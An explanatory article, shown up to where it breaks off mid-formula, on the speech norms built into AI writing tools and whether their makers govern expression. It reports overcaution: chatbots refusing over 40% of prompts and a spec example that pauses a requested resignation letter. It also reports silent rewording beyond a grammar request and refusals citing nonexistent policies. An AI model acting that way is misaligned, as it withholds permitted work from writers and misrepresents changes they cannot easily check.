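# Governing the speech norms built into general-purpose AI writing tools

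## AI writing tools and content moderation: the background

An AI writing tool is a general-purpose language model, or a feature that runs on one, that drafts, completes or edits text for a person. Examples include ChatGPT when someone asks it for a cover letter, and a button in an email program that makes a reply more polite. Content moderation, an older and more familiar practice, consists of a platform's decisions to remove, label, rank or restrict what its users post. Both shape what readers see, but moderation mostly deals with text that its author has already published, while a writing tool works on text before publication, usually in a window that only the writer can see.

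### What the tools do and how many people use them

Writing tools do three things. They draft a whole text from an instruction, such as a request for a post against a new parking charge. They suggest how to finish a sentence as a person types, and the person can accept the suggestion with a keystroke. They also revise existing text, from fixing the commas to changing the tone of every line.

In practice, people use AI writing tools in a mix of ways. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues gave 55 people access to a model while they wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Some asked for ideas, and some wanted only a review of their own draft. Others wrote an opening paragraph and had the model finish the essay, or had it write the whole thing. Twelve declined to let the model generate their essay at all. How much text the tool supplies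 also affects what the writer gets out of it. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which sentence-length suggestions did not improve the quality of the writing. Paragraph-length suggestions raised both quality and productivity, but left people feeling that the text was less their own.

ChatGPT alone now has a user base on the scale of the largest social networks. OpenAI, its maker, said in July 2026 that it had more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). The United Nations University (UNU) summarised 2025 research on ChatGPT traffic in which writing accounted for 24% of messages, down from 36%. With more than 2.5 billion messages a day, that is roughly 600 million daily messages about writing. Among work messages, the share was about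 40%. Two-thirds of the writing requests asked the model to change text the user had supplied, for instance by editing or translating it, so the typical user starts with their own words.

OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) still lists writing among the leading uses, alongside practical guidance and information-seeking. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, shows that writing comes up more often in work than outside it.

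Surveys give a rougher picture, because most of them ask about chatbots in general. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that about half use chatbots, and that 38% of those with jobs use them for tasks at work. The 2025/26 survey by DSIT, the UK government's science and technology department, found that 56% of adults had used AI that produces human-like text or speech in the previous three months. Both surveys count people who only ask questions. A more relevant French survey, reported in The Connexion's *AI usage on the rise in France*, found that 58% of AI users had used it for writing help, translation or better style.

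Researchers can also look for traces of AI in finished text, but their estimates vary widely. Chavda and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran a detection program over 10,000 English-language webpages they had collected in July 2026 and found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of them. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four pages had AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that this share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. The higher estimate corrects for the detector's errors and the makeup of the sample, which may explain part of the gap. The share is higher in some specialised fields. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) reports such signs in almost 90% of the papers in PMC, a large free archive of biomedical research, by the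 end of 2025. Liang (2026), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, measured rising AI use in consumer complaints, job postings and press releases, including those of the United Nations. These traces are weak evidence about AI's influence, because a light grammar check and a wholesale rewrite can both leave them.

Many people come across these tools without looking for them. Google added sentence completion to Gmail in 2018 and later a feature that drafts whole emails. Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to Word and Outlook, LinkedIn began testing AI-drafted posts in 2023, and Apple added rewriting tools to iPhones in 2024. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that use of Copilot, Meta AI and Grok differs little between age groups, and suggests this is likely because all three are built into products that are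 already widely used. Counts of ChatGPT messages miss most of the rewriting done inside such products, so they probably understate how much writing is now done with AI.

### How a language model acquires habits of expression

A language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it gives a high probability to the token that came next in the original text. To write, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text, and repeats the step. The model learns from examples what a complaint to a landlord sounds like and which adjectives newspapers attach to a strike, so developers don't have to teach it these patterns individually. The kinds of writing that make up most of the training text influence it most.

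A model at this stage makes a poor assistant. If a user asks for a letter, it may well continue with a second request for a letter, since a list of requests is also a kind of text. Developers therefore put the model through post-training, in which people or other models judge its answers and the developer adjusts it to make answers like the favoured ones more probable. The judges' preferences also affect answers on subjects they didn't review. If they tend to mark down angry letters, the model will drift towards calm ones, even on subjects that no judge saw or manager discussed.

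The last influence is the instructions the model receives at the time of use. Most products give the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's request. An office email product might use one to ask for a professional tone in every message. Users seldom see the system prompt, and their own requests can conflict with it. Some developers also publish a behaviour specification, which describes how the model should behave, but the model may not always follow it. Telling from outside which influence produced a given habit takes some work.

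The result may be called a speech norm, meaning a writing tool's regular tendency to refuse, soften, favour or reword certain content, whether or not anyone wrote it down as a rule. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which British adults wrote opinion paragraphs on political questions with and without help from Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT, and other people then gave their impressions of the writers. On nearly every measure, the three models shifted readers' impressions in the same direction, although different companies had trained them. Röttger and colleagues take this as a sign that the shifts belong to current AI writing assistance in general. That counts against the idea that a company is deliberately pushing its own line, but the shifts affect the writer just as much if no one intended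 them.

### Content moderation and the reach of free-expression rights

Platforms moderate because they receive a huge volume of posts, some of them illegal and many more unwelcome to users or advertisers. A company writes rules, and software or human reviewers apply them, often after a user has reported a post. Removing a post gets the most attention, but a platform can also attach a warning label, stop recommending it, or suspend the account that posted it.

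Free-expression rights chiefly bind governments, so a platform's removal of a post is usually not censorship in the legal sense, though people often call it that. The First Amendment to the US Constitution restrains public authorities, and Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights mostly does the same. If a city orders a newspaper not to print an article, a court can ask whether the city had the power to do so and whether its reason was good enough. When a social network deletes a post under its own terms, the author normally has no constitutional claim, and the company may have expressive rights of its own.

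A company's rules raise a different question from a state's because the company cannot fine or imprison anyone and its users can leave. But if many people depend on the service, its rules may in practice determine what they can say to one another, even though no voter chose those rules. Here, "private speech governance" refers to this situation, in which a company rather than a state sets and enforces limits on other people's expression. Theorists of platform power disagree about when the label fits, but it clearly fits a tool with a few thousand users and several rivals less well than one with a billion users.

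Some critics apply human rights standards to companies anyway, as a benchmark. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2024), of the free-speech organisation The Future of Free Speech, reviewed six chatbots' policies against those standards and judged their rules on hate speech and disinformation too vague and too broad. One international test for incitement to hatred considers six factors, including how widely the speech has spread. They noted that this factor is probably less worrying for a chatbot than for a social network, since a draft has no audience yet. But the chatbots' hate-speech rules seemed to them even stricter than those of social media.

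### One post, two systems

Suppose a tenant wants to post, "Our landlord is a crook and the council lets him get away with it. Don't rent from him."

If the tenant types this straight into a social network, the neighbours can read it at once. The landlord reports it as harassment. A reviewer or software checks it against the platform's rules, and the company leaves it up, limits its reach or takes it down. When large platforms remove a post, they normally tell the author which rule they applied, record the removal and allow an appeal. Companies total these records in transparency reports, their regular public accounts of their speech rules and how they applied them. The records are incomplete, because platforms block some uploads before anyone sees them and may not tell authors when a ranking system buries a post. Still, when a platform takes down a published post, some people may already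 have read it, and its author can find out that it has gone.

Now suppose the tenant first asks a writing tool to draft the post. The tool may refuse, meaning that it declines or evades the task. The tenant sees the refusal, but the platform and the neighbours never learn that a post was planned. When Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt tested chatbots for their February 2024 paper, they asked them, among other tasks, to write Facebook posts for and against contested statements, such as that white Protestants hold too much power in the United States. The chatbots refused to generate text for more than 40% of all the prompts, and they were generally willing to argue one side of a question but not the other. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt described their evidence for this imbalance as anecdotal, and the models are nearly three years old, so the 40% figure is no guide to current tools.

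Or the tenant pastes in the finished post and asks the tool to tidy it up. The tool might return something like "I've had a disappointing experience with my landlord and hope the council will look into it. Please do your research before renting." This example is invented, but models can change a writer's meaning when they edit. Abdulhai and colleagues asked models to edit student essays from 2021. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. A model told to correct only the grammar dropped the "perhaps" and added a condition that the student had not written, "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages".

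The tenant could reject the milder wording, but most people in a comparable position leave the text alone. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, writers were told to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and they changed it only 23% of the time. In 63% of cases, they then preferred it to the paragraph they had written themselves. This may mean that people accept whatever the tool gives them, or that the tool did its job. About half of those who preferred the AI version said that it expressed their opinion better. The tenant might have good reason to accept the milder wording, since calling a named person a crook can lead to a defamation suit, and any human editor would have raised that risk.

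Once the tenant posts the new version, the platform receives only a mild complaint, which gives moderators nothing to act on, and readers assume it is what the tenant thinks. The company behind the tool may have a log of the exchange, and the tenant may still have the original, but there is often no notice of what changed and no public count of such cases. Sentence completion leaves even less of a record. If the tenant types "our landlord is" and accepts the suggestion "difficult to deal with", there is no earlier version to compare with the post.

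However, the tool's power over the tenant is limited. A platform can remove a post against its author's wishes, but after a refusal or a softened draft, the tenant can still publish the first version unchanged, try a competing tool, or run one of the smaller open models on a home computer, as *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* notes that anyone online now can.

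People disagree about whether norms that act this early, and on this much writing, are a form of private speech governance less visible than the removal of posts, and about what disclosure and accountability would suit them. Those who think they are argue that a few companies now set the default wording for a large part of what people publish, and that outsiders cannot see what the tools refused or changed. Others answer that a writing tool is an ordinary product, or at most an editor, and that its maker should be free to choose its norms because the writer decides the final text. They add that forcing companies to explain those norms would give governments a new way to influence speech.

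## Deciding when a writing tool governs speech

Whether a writing tool governs speech depends partly on what "governs" means. Legal and media scholars began using the word in the 2010s to describe what social media companies did with their users' posts. Writing tools are a different kind of product, but the scholars' reasons for choosing the word provide most of a test for whether these tools govern speech.

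### What platform scholars mean by governance

For *The New Governors*, Klonick (2018) interviewed platform staff and drew on internal documents to learn how Facebook, Twitter and YouTube decided which content to leave up. Each company had a central body that made rules, procedures for applying them before and after publication, and a habit of revising them when governments, journalists or users pressed for changes. Klonick called this governance, and thought that lawyers' earlier attempts to treat the companies as company towns, broadcasters or newspaper editors each missed most of how they operated. A private university also has rules about speech, but hosting speech is incidental to its purpose and its rules reach only its own community, while the platforms' rules reach people all over the world.

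In the twentieth century, a free-speech dispute usually had two sides, a government and a speaker. *Free Speech Is a Triangle* (Balkin, 2018) adds a third, the companies that own the infrastructure people speak through, from social networks to payment systems. A government can still punish speakers directly, but it can also pressure one of these companies to silence them. Companies also govern speakers on their own initiative, through their terms of service and software, which Balkin calls private governance. They don't need a political motive to do this. Facebook wrote community rules because it sells its users' attention to advertisers, and people don't stay long where they feel unsafe.

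Tarleton Gillespie, a media scholar at Microsoft Research, argued that moderation is what platforms have to offer in *Moderation Is The Commodity*, a Techdirt excerpt from the book *Custodians of the Internet*. Anyone can build a site where users post whatever they like, Gillespie wrote, but it would soon fill with hate and pornography, and people would leave. Platforms moderate by recommending and featuring posts as well as removing them. Much the same holds for writing tools. The post-training that makes a model useful also gives it norms, so no developer can sell a writing tool without them.

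Governing speech is not wrong in itself. *Lawless* (Suzor) separates whether technology companies govern from whether they do so legitimately, which depends on the consent of the people they govern. For years, companies could say that the market provided this consent, because people who disliked a service's rules were free to choose another. *Digital constitutionalism* (Suzor, 2016) tested that idea against the terms of service of 15 large social media platforms and found that all of them gave the owner broad discretion, which left an unhappy user with little to do but leave. Suzor doubted that leaving was much of a check, since platforms barely competed on their rules and users found it hard to abandon an established network.

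Facebook once tried something closer to real consent. In 2009, it promised to treat user votes on its terms as binding if more than 30% of active users took part. In a 2012 vote, 88% of the 668,872 voters opposed its proposed changes, but less than 1% of its users had voted. Facebook made the changes and gave up binding votes.

Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, objected to treating moderation like a courtroom, where a moderator applies a rule to one post and the author appeals. There are far too many posts to handle this way. Talking to Hendrix (2022) on *The Sunday Show*, Douek guessed that Facebook had made about 300,000 decisions to take down content since their conversation began. Douek argued that platforms make their most important choices before anyone posts, such as which features to give users, how far to spread posts, and which kind of mistake to prefer.

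Klonick (2023), in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, replied that scholars had described moderation as a system for two decades and that nobody held the view Douek was attacking. The dispute matters for remedies because Klonick feared that Douek's approach would undo the procedural protections users had won. But both treat design choices as part of governance. This is even more important for writing tools than for platforms, because the maker of a writing tool shapes in advance how the model tends to write across millions of private sessions and rarely rules on anyone's sentence.

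### A test with five questions

Together, these accounts suggest five questions to ask about a writing tool:

1. Is there a regular norm?
2. Does it constrain or steer what the writer expresses?
3. Does an identifiable party control it?
4. Can the writer see it?
5. Can the writer refuse it, or leave, at low cost?

Klonick's platforms had written rules, but Douek's point about design choices is a reason to count unwritten tendencies too. One strange answer is not a norm, but a tool may have a clear norm about one topic and none about another. In *LLMs and the generation of moderate speech*, de Keulenaar (2025) put 526 controversial questions from Reddit to eight models, all now old. The models tended to refuse or use normative language on questions with a high risk of moderation, but their tone was much less consistent on questions that were merely controversial.

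A norm constrains expression if the tool won't produce certain text, and steers it if the tool makes one wording easier to get than another. Platform scholars count both as governance. Suzor includes design choices and ranking among the ways companies govern, and Gillespie describes platforms as shaping what people see even when they remove nothing.

It is harder to tell who controls a writing tool than who controls a social network, because several companies may shape one product. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, describe a hierarchy in which the model developer's instructions take priority over those of the company that builds a product on the model, and both take priority over the user's. They also warn that written instructions do not steer a model reliably. Here, therefore, a party controls a norm if it can find and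 change it, even imperfectly.

The questions about whether writers can see and refuse a change come from Suzor's emphasis on consent. Writers cannot agree to a change they don't know about, and their agreement means little if refusing would leave them much worse off.

Under this test, a company governs speech through a writing tool when it controls a regular norm that constrains or steers expression, and the writer either can't see that norm or can't easily avoid it. If the writer can do both, the norm is only advice. Without the last condition, every spelling checker would count as governing speech under the test, because a company controls its norms. But writers can see the red underline and easily ignore it.

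The test leaves out size, which mattered to Klonick. A tool with only a few hundred users can still govern their speech. The number of people affected is a better guide to how much accountability to demand than to whether the tool governs speech.

### Three cases from before chatbots

Gmail's Smart Compose, which finishes sentences as people type, is an early example of a speech norm built into writing software. Global News published a Reuters report, *Google blocks gendered pronouns like 'her' or 'him'*, that the feature would not suggest gendered pronouns because a wrong guess about someone's sex or gender identity might offend. According to Government Technology's *Question of the Day for 11/28/2018* (2018), when a Google research scientist wrote about meeting an investor, the software suggested, "Do you want to meet him?" The team tried several fixes that would have kept the pronouns,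 but none removed the bias completely.

Google told Mashable that a researcher had spotted Smart Compose assuming an investor was male during testing, and that its policy against suggesting gendered pronouns was already in place when the feature launched in May 2018. The public version never offered those pronouns. Users learned of the rule about six months later, when a product manager mentioned it to Reuters. Some of the coverage gave the impression that Google had taken something away from its users. WJCT's *Google Tweaks Email Program That Assumed An Investor Was Male*, for example, described a ban that followed the discovery of the problem.

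Google controlled the rule that kept Gmail from suggesting "him", and few of Gmail's 1.5 billion users could have guessed the rule existed, since they couldn't notice a suggestion that never appeared. Even so, this was not governance in any useful sense, because the rule barely steered anyone. It affected less than 1% of suggestions, and a person who wanted "him" could type it. Users can also switch such features off in their settings, as the University of Michigan's *Google* support page explains. The version Google rejected would have steered people more, by offering "him" to everyone who wrote about an investor. Google still disclosed little about what the software will or won't suggest. Its *Use Smart Compose in Gmail* page tells users only that language models can reflect human biases.

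Inclusive-language prompts steer writers more openly. Microsoft Word can underline terms that may exclude or offend some readers and suggest alternatives. Google added a similar feature to Docs for some business customers in 2022, and it drew complaints for flagging "landlord" and suggesting "property owner" or "proprietor". The prompt appears next to the word it concerns, and the word stays unless the writer accepts the change, so the prompt is advice, even if the writer finds it irritating or thinks software shouldn't comment on the word. It would be more than advice if an employer required staff to clear every flag before sending a document, though the employer would then be doing most of the governing.

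The most serious early case also has the most disputed facts. In 2022, a Chinese novelist who writes as Mitu said that WPS, a widely used Chinese word processor, had locked a draft of more than a million characters, with a notice that it might contain prohibited content. Kingsoft, which makes WPS, denied deleting any file from a user's computer. It said it had blocked other people from opening a shared link to an online document, as the law required.

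If Mitu's account is right, the software shut a writer out of unpublished work, and the case meets every part of the test. Mitu could see that WPS had locked the file but not which passage had caused it, and could not ignore the decision, as a Gmail user can. If Kingsoft's account is right, the company stopped a document from circulating, which is closer to ordinary content moderation. On either account, the governance was only partly private. Balkin calls it "collateral censorship" when a state makes one party answerable for another's speech. The company then tends to block too much, because losing a few customers hurts it less than repeated trouble with the authorities. Balkin likens this to old systems of press licensing, in which authors needed an official's permission before publishing.

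### Objections and replies

Human copyeditors and style guides impose norms too, and few people would call that private government. Malcolm Keating, a philosopher and copyeditor, takes up the comparison in *Copyediting and Philosophy, Part 3* (Blog of the APA, 2026). Keating accepts that copyeditors enforce norms that can favour some kinds of English over others, but argues that their advice serves a purpose the author has chosen. Someone who submits a paper to a journal wants to reach its readers, and the copyeditor knows what those readers expect. For an author who grew up with Singlish, a form of English spoken in Singapore, such help may decide whether journal editors take the paper seriously at all.

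A writing tool can offer the same help more cheaply, but unless the writer explains where the text is going, it may soften a grant application and a complaint about a landlord in the same way. The company behind it may also have different incentives from a publisher's. Balkin notes that the law expects publishers to defend their authors' words, because they have a stake in them, but doesn't expect this of companies that carry strangers' speech. The maker of a writing tool is probably more like those companies. It gains little from one user's blunt but effective sentence and may fear blame for a defamatory one, although a tool that is too cautious will also lose customers.

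The comparison with copyediting is mainly relevant to whether the writer can see the norm. A copyeditor usually marks changes and queries the doubtful ones, and a writing tool that did the same should be judged the same way. A writer can refuse a tool's norms more easily than a journal's house style, because an author who rejects the house style may have to publish somewhere else.

A writing tool is not a forum, and this affects whether it constrains or steers expression. Klonick worried mainly that platforms would deny people a fair opportunity to take part in public life. A writing tool can't do that, so its refusal, even when unreasonable, constrains expression much less than the removal of a post does.

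Rewriting is different because the tool affects what people say once they reach the forum. In *Speech in the Machine* (2023), the writers' organisation PEN America raised the possibility that AI would subtly influence expression, but admitted that much of its assessment was speculative. It also asked where original expression ends if someone uses AI as they might use a thesaurus. Unlike a thesaurus, which lists alternatives for the writer to choose from, a rewriting tool chooses the words and returns a finished paragraph. It therefore steers what the writer says, even though the writer remains free to publish anything.

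The right to reject a draft protects writers well only if they can see what the tool changed. When changes are easy to spot, this right makes the tool easier to refuse and is a good argument that it doesn't govern speech. The low rate of editing in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues doesn't refute that argument, since many writers may have liked what they got. But a tenant who asked for a grammar check and got back a post without the word "crook" would have to compare the two versions to notice the change. For someone writing in a second language, checking every line that carefully might take more time than the tool saved.

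Users can also switch to a competitor, and this is easier with writing tools than with social networks, which supports their makers' case. Someone who leaves Facebook leaves friends and readers behind, which is why Suzor thought exit was a weak check on platforms. Most people writing for themselves can paste their draft into another chatbot in a minute, though employees may have to use whatever their office has bought.

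Switching tools frees a writer from a norm only if the new tool writes differently, and the three companies' models that Röttger and colleagues tested mostly leaned the same way. Klonick foresaw something like this for platforms, which have reason to discourage whatever most users dislike, so that unpopular content becomes harder to post as their policies converge. Running an open model at home may allow a real escape, but few people will go to that trouble over the tone of an email. Competition is therefore a strong reply only on subjects where the tools disagree.

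The hardest objection is that an unintended tendency is not a rule. It raises doubts about both whether a regular norm exists and whether anyone controls it. Klonick recounts how a Facebook live video of the aftermath of the police shooting of Philando Castile disappeared in July 2016 and returned a few hours later with a warning label. Facebook blamed a technical glitch. If so, there was no norm, however serious the disappearance was. But if the same glitch had hit every video of a police shooting, users would have faced a limit as firm as a written ban, and only Facebook could have lifted it.

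In the Gmail case, Smart Compose had learned from existing text to treat investors as men, and there is no sign that anyone at Google told it to. Once the researcher noticed, the tendency became a choice for Google, because even leaving the software alone would have been a decision about how it wrote. The objection is still strong where a company has looked for a tendency and missed it, or cannot remove it without ruining the tool, but it is weaker where the company has never looked. If every model leans one way because most published writing does, "governance" may be the wrong word for the result.

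Even a clear finding that a writing tool governs speech would not show that the state should intervene. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, regards moderation as a company's expression of its own preferences, and argues that government interference violates the company's rights and makes matters worse. That argument extends easily to a writing tool, because every sentence it produces comes from a product the company designed. Even scholars who describe platforms as governing speech are cautious about state power. Klonick wanted platforms to try fixing their own systems before anyone turned to regulation. Balkin thought it generally a bad idea to hold social media companies to the First Amendment standards that bind a city government, and Suzor thought that applying the standards of a state directly to private platforms would be disastrous.

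## Tracing where a tool's speech norms come from

To work out who controls a speech norm, people first have to find where it enters the tool. If a writing tool returns the tenant's post without the word "crook", the cause might be the training text, post-training, a published rule against insults, the rewrite button's instructions or a separate filter that rejected a harsher draft. The tenant sees the same mild post in every case, but who would have to fix it depends on the cause.

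### Norms the model learns in training

The developer chooses which text to collect for training and which to filter out, and usually describes these choices publicly only in broad terms. Norms from the training data tend to appear as defaults that rival models share. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, compared models from five families and found that they leaned in largely similar directions on contested topics, both when stating opinions and when editing other people's posts. They suggest the models may have learned from much the same internet text. That is plausible, but developers also borrow each other's post-training methods, which could produce the same resemblance.

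A cleaner check is to compare a model before and after post-training. A habit that is present before post-training probably came from the pretraining data. Outsiders can make this comparison only when a developer releases both versions, as some makers of open models do.

The developer also controls post-training, through the instructions it gives the judges and the answers it chooses to reward. It rarely publishes either in full. In a February 2026 entry in its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI told users of GPT-5.2 Instant to expect answers "more measured and grounded in tone". It didn't explain how it had changed the tone, even though the change could affect every letter the model drafts.

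Norms from post-training tend to carry over from one subject or product to another because they are part of the model itself. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions*, Anthropic rewards its model Claude during post-training for political answers the company considers neutral, which can include lines about respecting "the importance of traditional values and institutions".

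### Published rules

Outsiders can study a behaviour specification more easily than any other layer because the developer, who writes it and can revise it at will, also publishes it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sorts its rules by who can override them. Nobody can override the "root" rules in a conversation. Many of the others are defaults that a user can change, or that a company building on the model can change for all its users. OpenAI revised the text in December 2025 and August 2026, but its notes on those revisions list no change to the rules on politics or editing.

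Such rules can affect a draft in quite specific ways. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a roommate advertisement that ends "No white people". The model should write a friendly advertisement, leave out the exclusion and explain why. If the user asks for "No parents" instead, the model should keep the exclusion.

On contested moral and political questions, OpenAI wants the model to describe the main views fairly and take no side unless the user or the company asks it to. OpenAI makes exceptions for questions such as whether slavery should be legal. If a user asks for an argument for one side, the model should generally write it, even if the argument is that Stalin was a good leader. It can also write a persuasive speech for an election candidate.

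OpenAI has a root rule that forbids content designed to manipulate the political views of a particular person or demographic group. One of its examples is a letter to persuade 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans. The company says it is being cautious because its models are becoming more persuasive. Campaigners routinely write for particular groups, so the rule could limit ordinary political writing, although users can still ask for a version aimed at everyone.

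Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) takes a similar approach to politics with fewer specific rules. The newsletter writer learntechmaury points out in *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution* that, beyond a short list of absolute prohibitions, Anthropic mostly avoids taking a stand on particular values in the document, partly because it wants people across the political spectrum to trust Claude. By default, Claude should give balanced information on political questions, keep its opinions to itself unless asked, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and make the best case for most viewpoints on request. Companies that build on Claude can change these defaults.

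The preference for neutral terms is meant for Claude's own answers. If it carried over into editing, it could weaken a writer's words, including loaded terms such as "crook".

OpenAI's explicit rule for editing is that when a user asks the model to transform a text, for example by translating or reformatting it, the model should change only what the user asked it to change. In a chat, it may also point out other problems. A model that followed this rule would not have dropped the student's "perhaps" during a grammar check, as one did in the study by Abdulhai and colleagues. But the rule is a default that another company can override, and it gives little guidance for a request as vague as "make this better".

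Anthropic relies on a more general instruction to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. It also tells Claude not to present deliberately watered-down work as a full effort. That would cover softening a text without saying so, though Claude doesn't have to give its reasons when it openly declines.

One of OpenAI's examples shows how much a specification can affect everyday writing. A user who is fed up with being passed over for promotion asks for a professional resignation letter. In OpenAI's preferred answer, the assistant reminds the user of an earlier plan to save for a home and pauses before drafting anything. OpenAI classes simply supplying the letter as a violation. A good friend might also tell the user to wait, but most people would not expect that from a word processor.

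A published rule is only weak evidence of what a model does. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the specification as a target, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI built to measure how well models follow the specification.

The wording is also open to interpretation. OpenAI once had a model rank answers by how well they fitted its specification, and warned that the results would depend on which model did the ranking, because the text is "inherently underspecified". The documents don't cover everything either. Anthropic may give Claude supplementary guidelines on subjects such as medical advice, and it wrote the constitution for its general-access models, so some specialised models don't fully fit it.

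A usage policy applies to the customer, not the model. The developer writes and publishes it, and can act against accounts that break it. Its norms may therefore have no effect on the text the tool produces. As of October 2025, OpenAI's policies prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, although its specification allowed the model to write a speech for a candidate. A campaign worker could get a speech from the tool and still break the terms by using it.

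### Instructions and filters added to the product

The company that runs a product writes its system prompt and can change it in an afternoon without retraining the model. Some companies publish these prompts, as Anthropic does for its Claude apps, but many do not. One sign that a norm comes from the system prompt is that the product's manner changes overnight while the model stays the same. In January 2026, OpenAI updated the system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant to make it more conversational, and told users that the system prompt was what had changed.

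A system prompt can also change the political slant of a model's edits. When Tsirtsis and colleagues added ideological viewpoints to the system prompt, the slant of the models' edits shifted predictably. A bias in favour of abortion weakened, and even reversed, as the added viewpoint became more conservative. OpenAI has pledged not to use ChatGPT's system messages to compromise objectivity, but users can't check this without seeing those messages.

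Individual features often have their own prompts. An "Improve my post" button, for example, sends the user's text to a model along with instructions that the user didn't write. The company offering the feature controls these instructions and seldom publishes them. If the button rewrites a post in one style and the same model uses another when asked directly, the instructions may explain the difference. Features can also disappear before anyone has studied them. LinkedIn dropped its tool for improving posts in 2026, after offering it for more than two years.

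Safety filters are separate programs that check a request before it reaches the model, or an answer before it reaches the user. The model's developer or the company hosting the product may run them. Both have a reason to keep the details private, since publishing them would help people get around the filters. OpenAI discloses that it may block specific requests this way, but says its specification does not cover such measures. A filter is a likely cause when an answer vanishes halfway through, or when unrelated requests get the same abrupt message. When the model itself refuses, its reply is more likely to mention the request and offer an alternative.

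The last layer consists of changes by a company that builds on someone else's model. It can add prompts and filters, and sometimes retrain the model on its own examples. OpenAI gives these companies broad latitude, trusting that those with overly restrictive rules will be less competitive. That assumes customers notice the rules. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI concedes that the user may not know. In another, the model follows a company's instruction to deflect questions about whether it is GPT-4, so someone using that product would not know which developer's specification to read.

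### Norms that come from the state

A government can impose norms on several layers at once, as China openly does. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate prohibited content, such as content that incites subversion of state power or damages the country's image. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model, for instance by further training, and report it to the authorities.

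In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee turned these duties into tests. Its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* required each provider to have a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. In sample checks, the model had to refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. The second group had to cover subjects such as China's political system and history, so a provider could not pass by refusing everything political. The committee also set requirements for checking training data and asked for a filter list of at least 10,000 keywords.

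With so many layers, it is hard to tell which one produced a particular refusal, but removing a layer can help. In January 2025, Wired tested the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model in DeepSeek's own app, on another company's platform and on a Wired computer. The most obvious censorship disappeared outside the app, but some bias remained in the model. A company outside China that builds a writing tool on a Chinese open model could therefore pass on norms that no law in its own country requires.

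OpenAI states that if a local law forces the model to omit something the specification would allow, the model should disclose the omission in each response, including what kind of information is missing and why.

Governments can also apply pressure without dictating what a tool may write. In July 2025, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". That November, Anthropic announced that its latest model had scored 94% for political even-handedness (Roytburg, *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*, 2025). The Decoder interpreted the company's work on neutrality as a way of bringing Claude into line with US political demands. The timing is consistent with that interpretation, but the order covered only government purchases, and any company that sells to people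 of all parties has a commercial reason to want a reputation for even-handedness. Users could not tell from Claude's answers which motive mattered more.

### Why outputs and explanations are weak evidence

Readers can rarely identify the layer from the text alone, because developers often put the same norm in several places. Anthropic has shaped Claude's political answers through both system prompts and training, so either might have contributed to a balanced answer. Different methods can also produce similar behaviour. In Anthropic's November 2025 test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, although different companies had trained them under different rules.

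When users ask the tool why it changed or refused something, it usually gives a fluent answer, which it produces like any other text, by predicting what a plausible explanation would look like. The model has no record of which judge's preference or which batch of documents gave it a habit, or of what a separate filter did after it finished writing. It can read its system prompt, but the company may have instructed it not to reveal the contents. Some refusals cite policies that don't exist.

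A model's stated opinions don't reliably predict how it edits. Across models and topics, Tsirtsis and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (r = 0.41) between the opinions models stated when asked directly and the slant of their edits. On atheism, the models expressed favourable opinions but tended to slant other people's posts against it. Someone who asked such a model whether it was biased against atheists might therefore get a reassuring answer even though its edits tended to disfavour atheism.

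A tool's explanation for a change can still be a useful lead. If it mentions a published rule, the user can look that rule up, but it takes an experiment to find out whether the rule caused the change.

### Removing one guideline at a time

The most direct experiment is to remove a suspected cause while keeping everything else the same, and see whether the behaviour changes. Tsirtsis and colleagues did this for "Explain this post", a feature on X that uses the model Grok to give readers background on someone else's post. The feature affects what readers learn about a post but doesn't change the post itself. But X had published the feature's prompt, which allowed a test that outsiders can rarely run on a rewrite button.

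The researchers chose 78 posts about abortion, half of them pro-choice and half pro-life, each from a different account. They sent each post to Grok five times with X's published prompt. Grok returned three one-sentence claims each time, for a total of 1,170. Another model, GPT-5.4, then classified each claim as pro-choice, pro-life or neutral.

When a post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported its stance and 10% opposed it. When a post was pro-life, most of the claims supported it and only 4% opposed it. To measure the imbalance, the researchers defined a support bias:

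support bias = P(pro-life claim | pro-life post) − P(pro-choice claim | pro-choice post)

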